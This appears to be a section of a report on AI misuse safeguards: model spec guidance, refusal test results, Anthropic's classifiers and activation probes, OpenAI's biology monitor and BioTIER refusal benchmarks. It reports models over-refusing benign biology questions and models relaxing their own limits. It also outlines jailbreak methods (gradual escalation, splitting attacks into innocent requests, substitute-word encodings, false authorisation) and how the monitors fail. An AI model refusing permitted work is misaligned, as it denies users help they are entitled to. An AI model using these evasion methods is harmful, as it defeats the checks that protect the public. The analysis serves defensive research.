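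Self-harm calls for more judgement. In the April 2025 edition of the Spec, OpenAI used self-harm instructions as an example of harm that a model could cause by doing as it was told, and asked for refusal or "extra caution", which leaves room for the model to keep talking with the user. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care in the 2026 edition includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Anthropic's guidance is mostly about how to answer rather than whether to. It trains every Claude model to respond to signs of distress with empathy and, when appropriate, to point the user towards a helpline, a professional or someone they trust.

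The value OpenAI places on human agency could conflict with protecting people at risk of suicide. Mowshowitz reads the new Spec as asking the model to warn people about a bad decision and then let them make it, which would be a terrible approach to suicide. The Spec does ask the model to consider how a user might feel after more thought, though, and gives the example of an angry email the sender would later regret. Someone in a suicidal crisis may also feel differently later, but the stakes are far higher, so the model needs a firmer rule.

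For violent content, developers rely mainly on context. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, describes how the spec divided content into prohibited, restricted and sensitive. Hazardous information was restricted, but the model could still transform text the user supplied, for example by translating it. Sensitive material such as gore was acceptable in a suitable context. The 2026 edition adds a subsection on using context carefully, which covers evidence of a user's intentions from the conversation and stored memories. This should help the model tell a novelist from someone writing a real threat, although users supply most of the context themselves and some of them lie about it.

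OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. If a model learns by reasoning over a document like this, easy examples could leave it uncertain about borderline requests, where o3 went wrong.

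### How Claude Fable 5.1 did in different categories

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, are a good measure of what training achieves by itself because the company ran them without its probes and later monitoring. The single-request tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin Chinese. Anthropic has since released a successor, Fable 5.2.

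Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, the lowest of the five Claude models compared. The other four scored between 96.34% and 97.09%. With the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, Fable 5.1 scored 99.53%, almost equal to the best score. The prompt cut its share of harmful responses from 5.33% to 0.47%, but cut Claude Opus 5's only from 3.66% to 1.46%.

Whether this justifies the rise in over-refusal, from zero to 0.34%, depends on how common harmful requests are and how much harm the answers could do. If 1 in 1,000 requests on these subjects is harmful, the system prompt adds about 70 wrongful refusals for every harmful answer it prevents. That is clearly worthwhile if the answer would have helped someone poison a water supply, but much less clearly so if it would have given slightly too much detail about recreational drugs.

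Without a system prompt, most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give closely related practical details. In one test, it declined to name a dose for an injection, then described specific ways to make the injection safer. Anthropic grades these tests strictly, and many of the responses it marked as failures discouraged drug use.

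Whether such a response is a failure depends on the category. Some health services teach people who inject drugs how to do it more safely, because many will inject regardless. Advice on handling a nerve agent more safely has no comparable public benefit, and it could remove one of the obstacles that protect everyone else. A model trained to give safe responses has to learn which related details are safe to include for each kind of harm separately.

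Anthropic also tests longer conversations. Its policy experts describe a user, including the user's aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. The table shows the areas for which Anthropic lists exact figures.

| Area | Single harmful requests, no system prompt | Single harmful requests, claude.ai | Long conversations, no system prompt | Long conversations, claude.ai |
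|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 100% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Child safety | 99.90% | 99.98% | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Disordered eating | 95.69% | 99.43% | – | – |
| Election integrity | 99.67% | 100% | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

Anthropic warns against comparing the conversation scores across categories, because it grades each category against a different rubric. The model's lower score for suicide (60%, compared with 84% for child safety) could mean that it handles suicide worse, or only that the suicide rubric is stricter. Comparisons along a row are safer, since the rubric stays the same. The system prompt made a big difference in two categories and no detectable difference in conversations about elections.

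Anthropic reports that, without a system prompt, the model did worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5, in long conversations about biological weapons and violent extremism. The claude.ai prompt helped close these gaps. It helped most with biology, suicide and child safety, and less with violent extremism. The model did worse on extremism partly because it was slightly more likely to speak as an extremist when the user called this an academic or historical exercise.

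One possible reason for the difference is that some failures are easier to fix with an instruction than others. When Fable 5.1 described self-harm as a way to get relief, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling it not to. It's harder to write an instruction that helps a model judge whether a historical exercise is genuine.

### Why training weakens in long conversations

In the suicide and self-harm tests, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt mishandled 0.7% of single risky requests but 40% of conversations. If each message in a conversation carried an independent 0.7% risk, the chance of a failure would take about 73 messages to reach 40%. The comparison is rough because the two tests have different grading rules and the simulated users were trying to steer the model. Still, it suggests that a long conversation carries more risk than the same number of separate requests.

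A model writes each reply as a continuation of everything before it, including its own earlier replies. Once it has helped with several steps of a project, helping with the next looks like the natural continuation. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Either mistake then becomes part of the text the model continues.

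Attackers take advantage of this. Yuan and colleagues describe a common pattern in which someone starts with a respectable purpose, such as coursework or security research, and moves from general discussion to specifics such as materials and quantities. No step is much worse than the one before. Attackers can also claim to have permission. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model, accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

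Safe-completion training doesn't fully solve this problem, because an answer can be safe by itself and still be useful as one part of something harmful. In a cybersecurity example, the testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. In ten sessions, its testers split an attack into requests that were each defensive or educational, without revealing the target or the overall goal. Six of these sessions produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers succeeded only by using a second, weaker model for the critical steps.

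Training also does little against an attacker who keeps retrying. A trained refusal depends on the model's weights, which don't change during a conversation, and unless the product stores memories, each new conversation starts without any record of the last. Detecting that someone has already tried a hundred times therefore requires a system that keeps records across conversations.

### When a trained response is enough

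Training alone is a reasonable defence where a single failure does limited harm and the conversation usually contains the context needed to judge the request. Most requests for violent fiction, history and journalism meet both conditions, as do general questions about how crimes happen. A separate filter would have to be very accurate to improve on the model's judgement, and the filter in the previous section's example flagged thousands of legitimate requests for every real threat. Threats against real people and attack planning are exceptions, because the harm is greater and the user has a reason to hide the context.

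Training a model to refuse isn't enough on its own to keep it from helping with mass-casualty weapons. The model would have to withstand thousands of attempts by people who can study its weaknesses, and expert jailbreakers have repeatedly got past the refusals of models that had no other protection. Anthropic doesn't rely on training alone, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a product that still has separate biology safeguards and a fallback. Trained refusals remain useful as a first layer because they handle casual requests.

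For self-harm, where a refusal is rarely the best choice, the trained response is the most important part of the defence. A classifier can detect that someone may be at risk, and a reviewer may be able to arrange help later, but in the meantime the person reads what the model writes. Even with the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 mishandled about 6% of the long test conversations. These were deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower, but it would still be too high for a product with many users in crisis. This is a good reason to add a system that tracks risk across the whole conversation.

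## Classifiers that block weapons assistance

A trained refusal comes from the same model that the attacker is trying to manipulate, so it has already failed if a role-play or a cipher gets the model to write a dangerous answer. An external classifier can still block that answer, and the developer can update the classifier without retraining the main model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described how their weapons classifiers work and what happened when they asked people to attack the classifiers.

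### From written rules to training data

A classifier learns from examples, and real attempts to build weapons are too rare to supply enough of them. Anthropic instead writes rules and has language models produce the examples. The rules form a *classifier constitution*, which describes both allowed and restricted content. For chemical weapons, Anthropic restricts help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, or with scaling up their production. It allows high-school chemistry, the properties of household chemicals and lists of common medications.

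The company turns these rules into a classifier in four steps:

1. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Anthropic varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model reads descriptions of known attacks and invents new ones, including attacks that run over several messages.
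4. Anthropic adds harmless requests from contractors and trains a language model on the whole collection to tell restricted content from allowed content.

Without the allowed categories, a classifier could do well in training by flagging anything that mentions a chemical. Since the rules are in plain language, staff can respond to a new threat by editing them and generating fresh examples. Anyone with access to the rules can also check what the classifier is meant to block.

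The first version had two classifiers. An input classifier checked the request, including for attempts to agree on a private code with the model. An output classifier checked the answer as the model generated it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and if the estimate passed a threshold, the answer stopped. Users could therefore still read answers as they appeared.

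### Results of the first version

Anthropic's main results from February 2025 come from two different systems. The first was a prototype built to be as hard to break as possible. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none succeeded. Even across all their attempts combined, no participant got more than six answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, so it was not usable as a product.

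The second system was more practical and was designed to block help with chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

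The 86% was measured on a selected set of attacks, from which Anthropic had removed prompts that failed even on a model without refusal training. On a sample of prompts from the human attackers, a model with no refusal training gave a harmful answer to about 16%, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to about 14%. Adding the prototype's input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rates were low partly because attackers had reworded the questions so heavily that the answers were often no longer harmful. Still, on these prompts the classifiers reduced harmful answers far more than the training did.

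A public challenge that month had less favourable results. For a week, anyone could try to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who passed at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another, who fed the model parts of the answer to the last question, had come close.

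Attackers had some advantages that they would lack in reality. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have fixed weaknesses and investigated users who kept triggering the classifiers. But a real attacker could keep trying for longer than a week. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the first version as having come close to preventing universal jailbreaks, which seems fair.

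### Reading the answer together with the request

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in classifiers that read requests and answers separately. As Cunningham and colleagues describe, attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through a long, otherwise harmless text, then have the model put them together. Attackers could also have the model write its answer in substitute words that seemed innocent to anyone who had not read the request.

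Such disguises make the model less accurate, because it has to do the decoding as well as the science. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. An attacker who needs an accurate protocol would therefore get a worse one. The gap between the two disguises is worrying, though, because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

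The solution was an *exchange classifier*, which reads each part of the answer together with the request that led to it. Substitute words are much easier to recognise next to the instruction to use them. Anthropic didn't need a new training method, since its existing input classifier worked well when it could read the answer too. But the exchange classifier was larger than the output classifier it replaced, so the total computation required rose by about 50%.

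In bounty programmes, attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on a rebuilt version of the first design, and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. A vulnerability was high-risk if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and, by the attackers' own accounts, took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

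### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. A *cascade* runs a small classifier on every conversation and a larger, more accurate one only on those the small one flags. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

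In Anthropic's first cascade, a small language model screened traffic and passed about 10% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which was roughly three times the small model's size. The cascade, a newer model and engineering improvements together cut computation to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used. In 569,000 bounty attempts, attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities, and no single jailbreak got answers to all the questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

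However, Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty shows what people will find for a prize of up to $35,000, but a well-funded group could hire similar experts or build similar tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no equivalent expert result for the production system that followed, so its good bounty results don't show that it would have withstood the same experts.

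The small language model still had to run on every conversation and used about 77% of the cascade's compute. The production system replaced it with a probe.

### How the probe works

A probe reads activations that the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small external classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

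At token t, the probe's estimate is

p(harmful) = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at that token, taken from every layer of the model and joined end to end. W contains one learned weight for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The raw score, z_t, is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, plus b, and can be any number. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) converts the score to a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50%, 4 becomes 98%, and −4 becomes 2%.

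A single odd token can produce a high score by accident. During training, Anthropic therefore averages the raw scores over the last 16 tokens, or about a dozen words:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) ÷ 16

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +12. The average is −3, which is a probability of about 5%, so the spike alone wouldn't cause a flag. A real protocol would keep the score high over many tokens. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked best. In deployment, Anthropic instead uses a running average that favours recent tokens, because it requires storing only one number.

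The harder problem is that each training example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to judge the exchange at every token. Two exchanges might open with the same chemistry question, and only one might go on to something dangerous. If training treated every token equally, the probe would learn to give the harmless shared opening a 50% probability of harm.

Cunningham and colleagues solve this with a *softmax-weighted loss*. A loss is a measure of error that training tries to reduce, and theirs is

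loss = sum over t of w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = e^(z̄_t ÷ τ) ÷ (sum over all tokens s of e^(z̄_s ÷ τ))

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard measure of error that is close to zero when a confident estimate is correct and large when it is wrong. The weights w_t add up to 1, and τ controls how strongly they favour the tokens with the highest scores. Anthropic set τ to 1.

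The weighting is asymmetric because it favours high scores, not simply confident ones. Two made-up exchanges of 250 tokens show the effect:

- In a harmful exchange, the first 200 tokens are innocent and score −4, and the last 50 are dangerous and score +4. With equal weights, the loss would be about 3.2, and training would push up the scores of the innocent opening. With softmax weights, the opening counts for about 0.1% of the total and the loss is about 0.02, so training leaves the probe almost unchanged.
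- In a harmless exchange, 249 tokens score −4 and one scores +4 even after averaging. With equal weights, the loss would be only about 0.03. With softmax weights, that one token counts for 92% of the total, and the loss rises to about 3.7.

The probe therefore incurs no penalty for treating the start of a harmful exchange as harmless, but it incurs a large one for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. This matches how the system works in use, where one flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

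In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so it would be a poor choice to make the final decision alone.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the production system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 and combines the two raw scores:

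final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks any request with a final score above 0. A harmless question about growing yeast might score +3 on the probe and −5 on the classifier, for a final score of −0.6, so the user gets an answer. A disguised weapons request might score +6 on the probe and −2 on the classifier, for a final score of +2.4, so the system blocks it even though the classifier scored it as harmless.

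Combining a probe with an external classifier helps only if the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their scores agreed less closely than those of two external classifiers, and that the combination worked much better than two external classifiers together. One plausible reason is that a disguised request works only if the main model can decode it. The decoded meaning may then show up in that model's activations, while an external classifier receives only the disguised text.

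Anthropic ran the production system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in every 110 exchanges that the classifier checked. Attackers spent 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts, and they found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No jailbreak got the model to answer all eight questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model.

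Cunningham and colleagues, who published the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, compare four systems:

| System | Computing cost (rebuilt first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
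| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the production system uses about one twenty-eighth as much compute as the rebuilt first design and one fortieth as much as the exchange classifier.

The evidence that the production system is harder to break is weaker. If it were only as robust as the rebuilt first design, it would still do at least this well about 15% of the time by chance. The tests also differed. The systems protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the prizes and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the cascade. The production system is probably at least as robust as the earlier ones, but one vulnerability is too few to show how much better it is.

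Refusals fell by about a third compared with the rebuilt version, which refused 0.073% of traffic. This is a fairer comparison than using the first version's published figure of 0.38%, which makes the improvement look larger. The production system refused slightly more than the two systems before it.

None of this helps if the classifier isn't running or its decision has no effect. During the bounty programme for the first prototype, one attacker appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag. The Next Web describes a larger failure of the same kind, in which biology classifiers weren't running on Anthropic's contractor platforms for eleven months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that reliable infrastructure is a security requirement, and recommend testing the whole system as well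 as the classifier.

### OpenAI's biology monitor

OpenAI's monitor also starts with a cheap check, but that check identifies only the topic of a conversation, whereas Anthropic's probe looks for harmful content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an early version for biology. It scanned users' messages, the model's use of outside tools, and its final answers. Anything about biology went to a reasoning model, which compared it with three categories:

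- *Biological weaponization* covers help with almost no legitimate use, such as getting around the screening that DNA suppliers carry out.
- *High-risk dual-use biology* covers meaningful help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying an agent that can copy itself, even though vaccine research may need the same help.
- *Low-risk dual-use biology* covers general explanations that wouldn't directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

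Recognising a topic is easier than recognising a threat, so a fast classifier can do it well. However, every ordinary biology question then needs the slower model, and a dangerous request could avoid that model if its topic is disguised. The activation classifiers that OpenAI has since added should make topics harder to disguise.

OpenAI reports *recall*, the share of relevant content that a system catches, and *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct. In 2025, the topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7% on data that resembled real traffic. The reasoning model had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a harder test that included borderline cases and jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version. If both recall figures applied to the same requests and the mistakes were independent, the whole system would catch about 80%. OpenAI accepted more false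 positives to get higher recall.

For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI reports results for the complete system on a new set of difficult cases. Recall for biology was 87.7% on users' prompts, 89.7% on the model's answers and 94.8% overall. Because the test cases changed, these figures don't show how much the monitor improved.

The figures suggest that the system's misses on prompts and answers overlap. If the overall figure counts a case as caught when the system flags either the prompt or the answer, independent mistakes would leave only about 1.3% of cases undetected. The actual figure was 5.2%, four times as high. Some requests are apparently hard to recognise from both the prompt and the answer, as successfully disguised requests would be.

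Recall on a fixed set of examples is not comparable with Anthropic's count of vulnerabilities, because attackers adapt to what they learn. OpenAI's tests with people are more informative for this comparison. Before the 2025 release, 16 experienced testers with relevant PhDs submitted 179 sets of conversations, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided that its rules allowed the content. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI fixed them. The institute had access to the monitor's reasoning and policy text, which ordinary attackers would not have.

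FAR.AI, another outside tester, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three ways to bypass some, but not all, of the defences. It judged the system more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. Its main concern was that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so a failure there could compromise the whole system.

OpenAI also tested whether the protected model helped beginners. People with science backgrounds outside biology took hour-long quizzes about producing anthrax and abrin, a plant toxin. The average score on the abrin quiz was 50.5% with the model and 44.7% without it. On the anthrax quiz, it was 36.9% with the model and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only large effects, so the model could still have given moderate help. Written quizzes are also a poor measure of whether someone could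 do the laboratory work.

The model behind the monitor has since become much harder to manipulate, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes to new training methods. In OpenAI's test with fixed jailbreaks on high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% and GPT-6 Astra resisted 97.3%. Four private testing firms also found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. If the model now stops most known attacks, the monitor mainly has to deal with new ones. OpenAI has kept the monitor and says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

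### Why this design suits weapons

Both companies benefit because the subject is narrow. Anthropic can describe restricted chemistry in fairly few categories, and its probe can clear about 94.5% of traffic without further checks. A cascade would save much less money if many ordinary conversations resembled the restricted ones. The narrow subject also probably confines most wrongful refusals to the small group of users who work in biology and chemistry.

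The design also relies on attackers needing long, accurate answers. Anthropic assumes that a model can give a non-expert significant help only if its information is detailed, covers most of the steps, and is reliable, since a non-expert can't check it. A classifier can interfere with all three conditions by stopping an answer halfway, forcing the attacker to use a disguise that makes the model less accurate, or blocking enough steps to leave gaps in the plan. This is why both companies concentrate on universal jailbreaks and worry less about a single bad answer.

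Averaging over 16 tokens depends on the same assumption. A detailed protocol runs to hundreds of words, so the probe can produce consistently high scores before the user has read much of it. A harmful message of one short sentence might end before the average rose far.

The assumption is weaker for experts, who can recognise a wrong quantity and fill in missing steps, and who may need help with only one step. OpenAI's threat model includes both experts and beginners. OpenAI expects an attacker to need weeks or months of repeated requests, which gives it time to notice. When it ran two days of its own testers' traffic through its enforcement process, every active tester was flagged, and staff banned all the accounts. But those testers were asking dangerous questions constantly, and an expert who asked one carefully worded question a week would be much harder to find.

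Weapons assistance can do such severe harm that this many false flags are acceptable, but there is still a limit. By the earlier calculation, blocking what the production system flags is justified if one bad answer does more than about 5,300 times the harm of one wrongful refusal. For the first prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, a bad answer would have to do more than 4 million times the harm.

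## What biology safeguards cost legitimate users and what they miss

Anthropic's late-2025 production classifier flagged about one exchange in 2,000. When the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used a much less selective safeguard that sent most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model, whether or not they had anything to do with weapons.

### Launching with biology closed

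Anthropic's classifiers previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it broadened what they block because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

One test involved adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell in unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Models of Fable 5's class, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models. Both gene therapists and someone designing a dangerous virus would need this skill. But shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result falls far short of showing that these models could design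 a dangerous virus.

The worry about well-resourced groups rests on rough estimates from Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which Mowshowitz reviews in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). For each such group, Anthropic puts the chance of an attempt to make something much worse than Covid-19 at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single group. Mowshowitz quotes an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what about ten such groups would produce. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and Mowshowitz thinks even the top is too low, partly because accidental release seems more likely to him than Anthropic assumes.

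Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until it had a more precise classifier, but it estimated that this would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. In early data, fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback, including fallbacks for cybersecurity and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Even with an average that low, a virologist could get a fallback in nearly every session.

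Anthropic knew that biologists would find this frustrating, and Mowshowitz called the classifiers "draconian". The biologists had a real grievance, because researchers outside the company could pay for Fable 5 and still not get the help that Anthropic's own protein designers got from Mythos 5, the same underlying model. At launch, Anthropic announced that those designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with it.

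### Why a fallback costs less than a refusal

At launch, a flagged biology question went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice about the switch. By August, flagged questions went to Opus 5 instead. Someone who asked what a high white-cell count meant would still get an answer, probably a good one.

Falling back to a weaker model harms a legitimate user less than refusing, because the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers instead of the whole answer. If the weaker model's answer to an everyday health question is 90% as useful, a wrongful fallback does a tenth of the damage of a wrongful refusal, so the developer can make ten times as many wrongful fallbacks for the same total damage. A protein designer who gets an answer only 30% as useful loses far more.

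Falling back to a weaker model withholds the same help from attackers as from legitimate users. The two models answer a question about blood tests nearly identically, so the fallback takes little from the user and protects nobody. On viral shell design, the weaker model's answer is much worse, which hinders both attackers and gene therapists. A fallback therefore makes an over-broad classifier much more bearable for the public but does little for working biologists. It also needs attention as models improve, because a stronger fallback model gives flagged attackers more help.

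### The August rewrite

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, took comments from internal and external experts, produced new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it could do more for doctors and nurses.

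Anthropic places biology requests on a spectrum from clearly benign, through dual-use, to clearly harmful. It sets the classifier's boundary before the dual-use range, among requests that are very likely benign. Anthropic calls the range between this boundary and the first dual-use requests a *safety margin*. The classifier blocks requests in this margin even though Anthropic considers them very low-risk.

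A margin catches dual-use requests that look slightly more innocent than they are, either because the classifier misjudges them or because an attacker has disguised them. A less accurate classifier needs a wider margin, and at launch the margin covered almost all of biology. Anthropic could have narrowed it by making the old classifier less sensitive, but that would have let more dual-use requests through. Better rules and training data allowed a narrower margin without, at least in principle, missing any more of these requests.

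Judging by the 85% reduction, most of what the launch classifier caught was material that Anthropic was willing to let its strongest public model handle two months later. Some of the reduction could also come from the new classifier missing content it should catch. Anthropic says only that it checked that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, which is hard to weigh against a precise figure for the benefit.

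Patients and students benefited most from the rewrite. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, where scientists had the most to gain from the model.

### How 52 models handled the same questions

The BioTIER benchmark allows comparison across developers. According to Marshall and colleagues, fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt passed three rounds of expert review. The highest-risk tier has 249 prompts, on subjects such as obtaining live dangerous pathogens, and the dual-use tier has 149. A model should refuse all 398 prompts in these two tiers when an ordinary user asks, and answer the other 144, which cover plain biology and harmless questions about risky subjects.

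The researchers ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. A jury of three language models voted on whether each reply contained what the user had asked for. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, but general information in place of the requested detail counted as a refusal. Safe responses therefore earn credit on the hazardous prompts and lose it on the benign ones.

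Correct refusals ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest share of the 52 models. SecureBio, where Marshall and colleagues work, has since tested newer models. The October and November results in this table come from its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

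| Model and date of test (2026) | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, original test | 5.6% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, May | 45.5% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, July | 73.5% | within about 2 points of May |
| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | about 80% | 97–99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, original test | 96.4% | 76.3% |
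| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | about 99% | 56.7% |

A developer can apparently go from refusing very little to refusing well over 80% of hazardous prompts while still refusing few benign ones. Refusals of legitimate requests rise mainly over roughly the last ten percentage points. Compared with Grok 4.7 in October, Opus 5.5 in November refused about 10 more of every 100 hazardous prompts and about 41 more of every 100 benign ones.

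Whether the stricter safeguards are worthwhile depends on who is asking. Suppose that people ask 1,000 benign questions of this kind for every hazardous one. The stricter safeguards would then block about 3,900 extra benign questions for each extra hazardous one. That is worthwhile if answering a hazardous question does, on average, more than 3,900 times the harm of a wrongful refusal. If every hazardous question came from a real attacker, the ratio would be 1,000,000, as assumed earlier, and the stricter safeguards would easily be worthwhile. But many people with a question from the dual-use tier are scientists. If only 1 in 1,000 of those asking hazardous questions meant harm, the average would drop to about 1,000, and the extra strictness would do more harm than it prevented. A more capable model would strengthen the case for strictness, because it would help the one attacker more.

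These refusals affect the general public less than the scores suggest. Ten of the 24 benign themes are deliberately close to the boundary, on subjects such as virology, biosafety and bioweapons, and the wrongful refusals by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 cluster there. Someone asking about photosynthesis would rarely be refused. Marshall and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models are more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. A student asking how a dangerous pathogen works may therefore get less help from Claude than from a rival model, although an explanation is usually much less useful to an attacker than a protocol.

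The benchmark also suggests what happened when requests fell back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in June. Opus 4.8 by itself refused about 95% of the hazardous prompts, so it would probably also have refused a dangerous request that set off Fable 5's classifier. But it was also among the models that over-refused most on benign prompts, so some innocent users with requests near the boundary must have been denied an answer from Fable 5 and then from Opus 4.8, the weaker model.

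### Safeguards that change after release

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about 46% of the hazardous prompts in May and 74% in July. The model wrote all of the May refusals itself, but nearly all of the July ones were blocks by Google's system outside the model. Google had apparently added or tightened a filter, and the model still answered almost every benign prompt. This is good evidence that a separate classifier can make up for weak refusal training without much over-refusal, at least up to that refusal rate.

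Over similar periods, however, refusals fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20. Grok 4.7's refusals fell in the autumn, which SecureBio also attributes to a change in system-level blocks.

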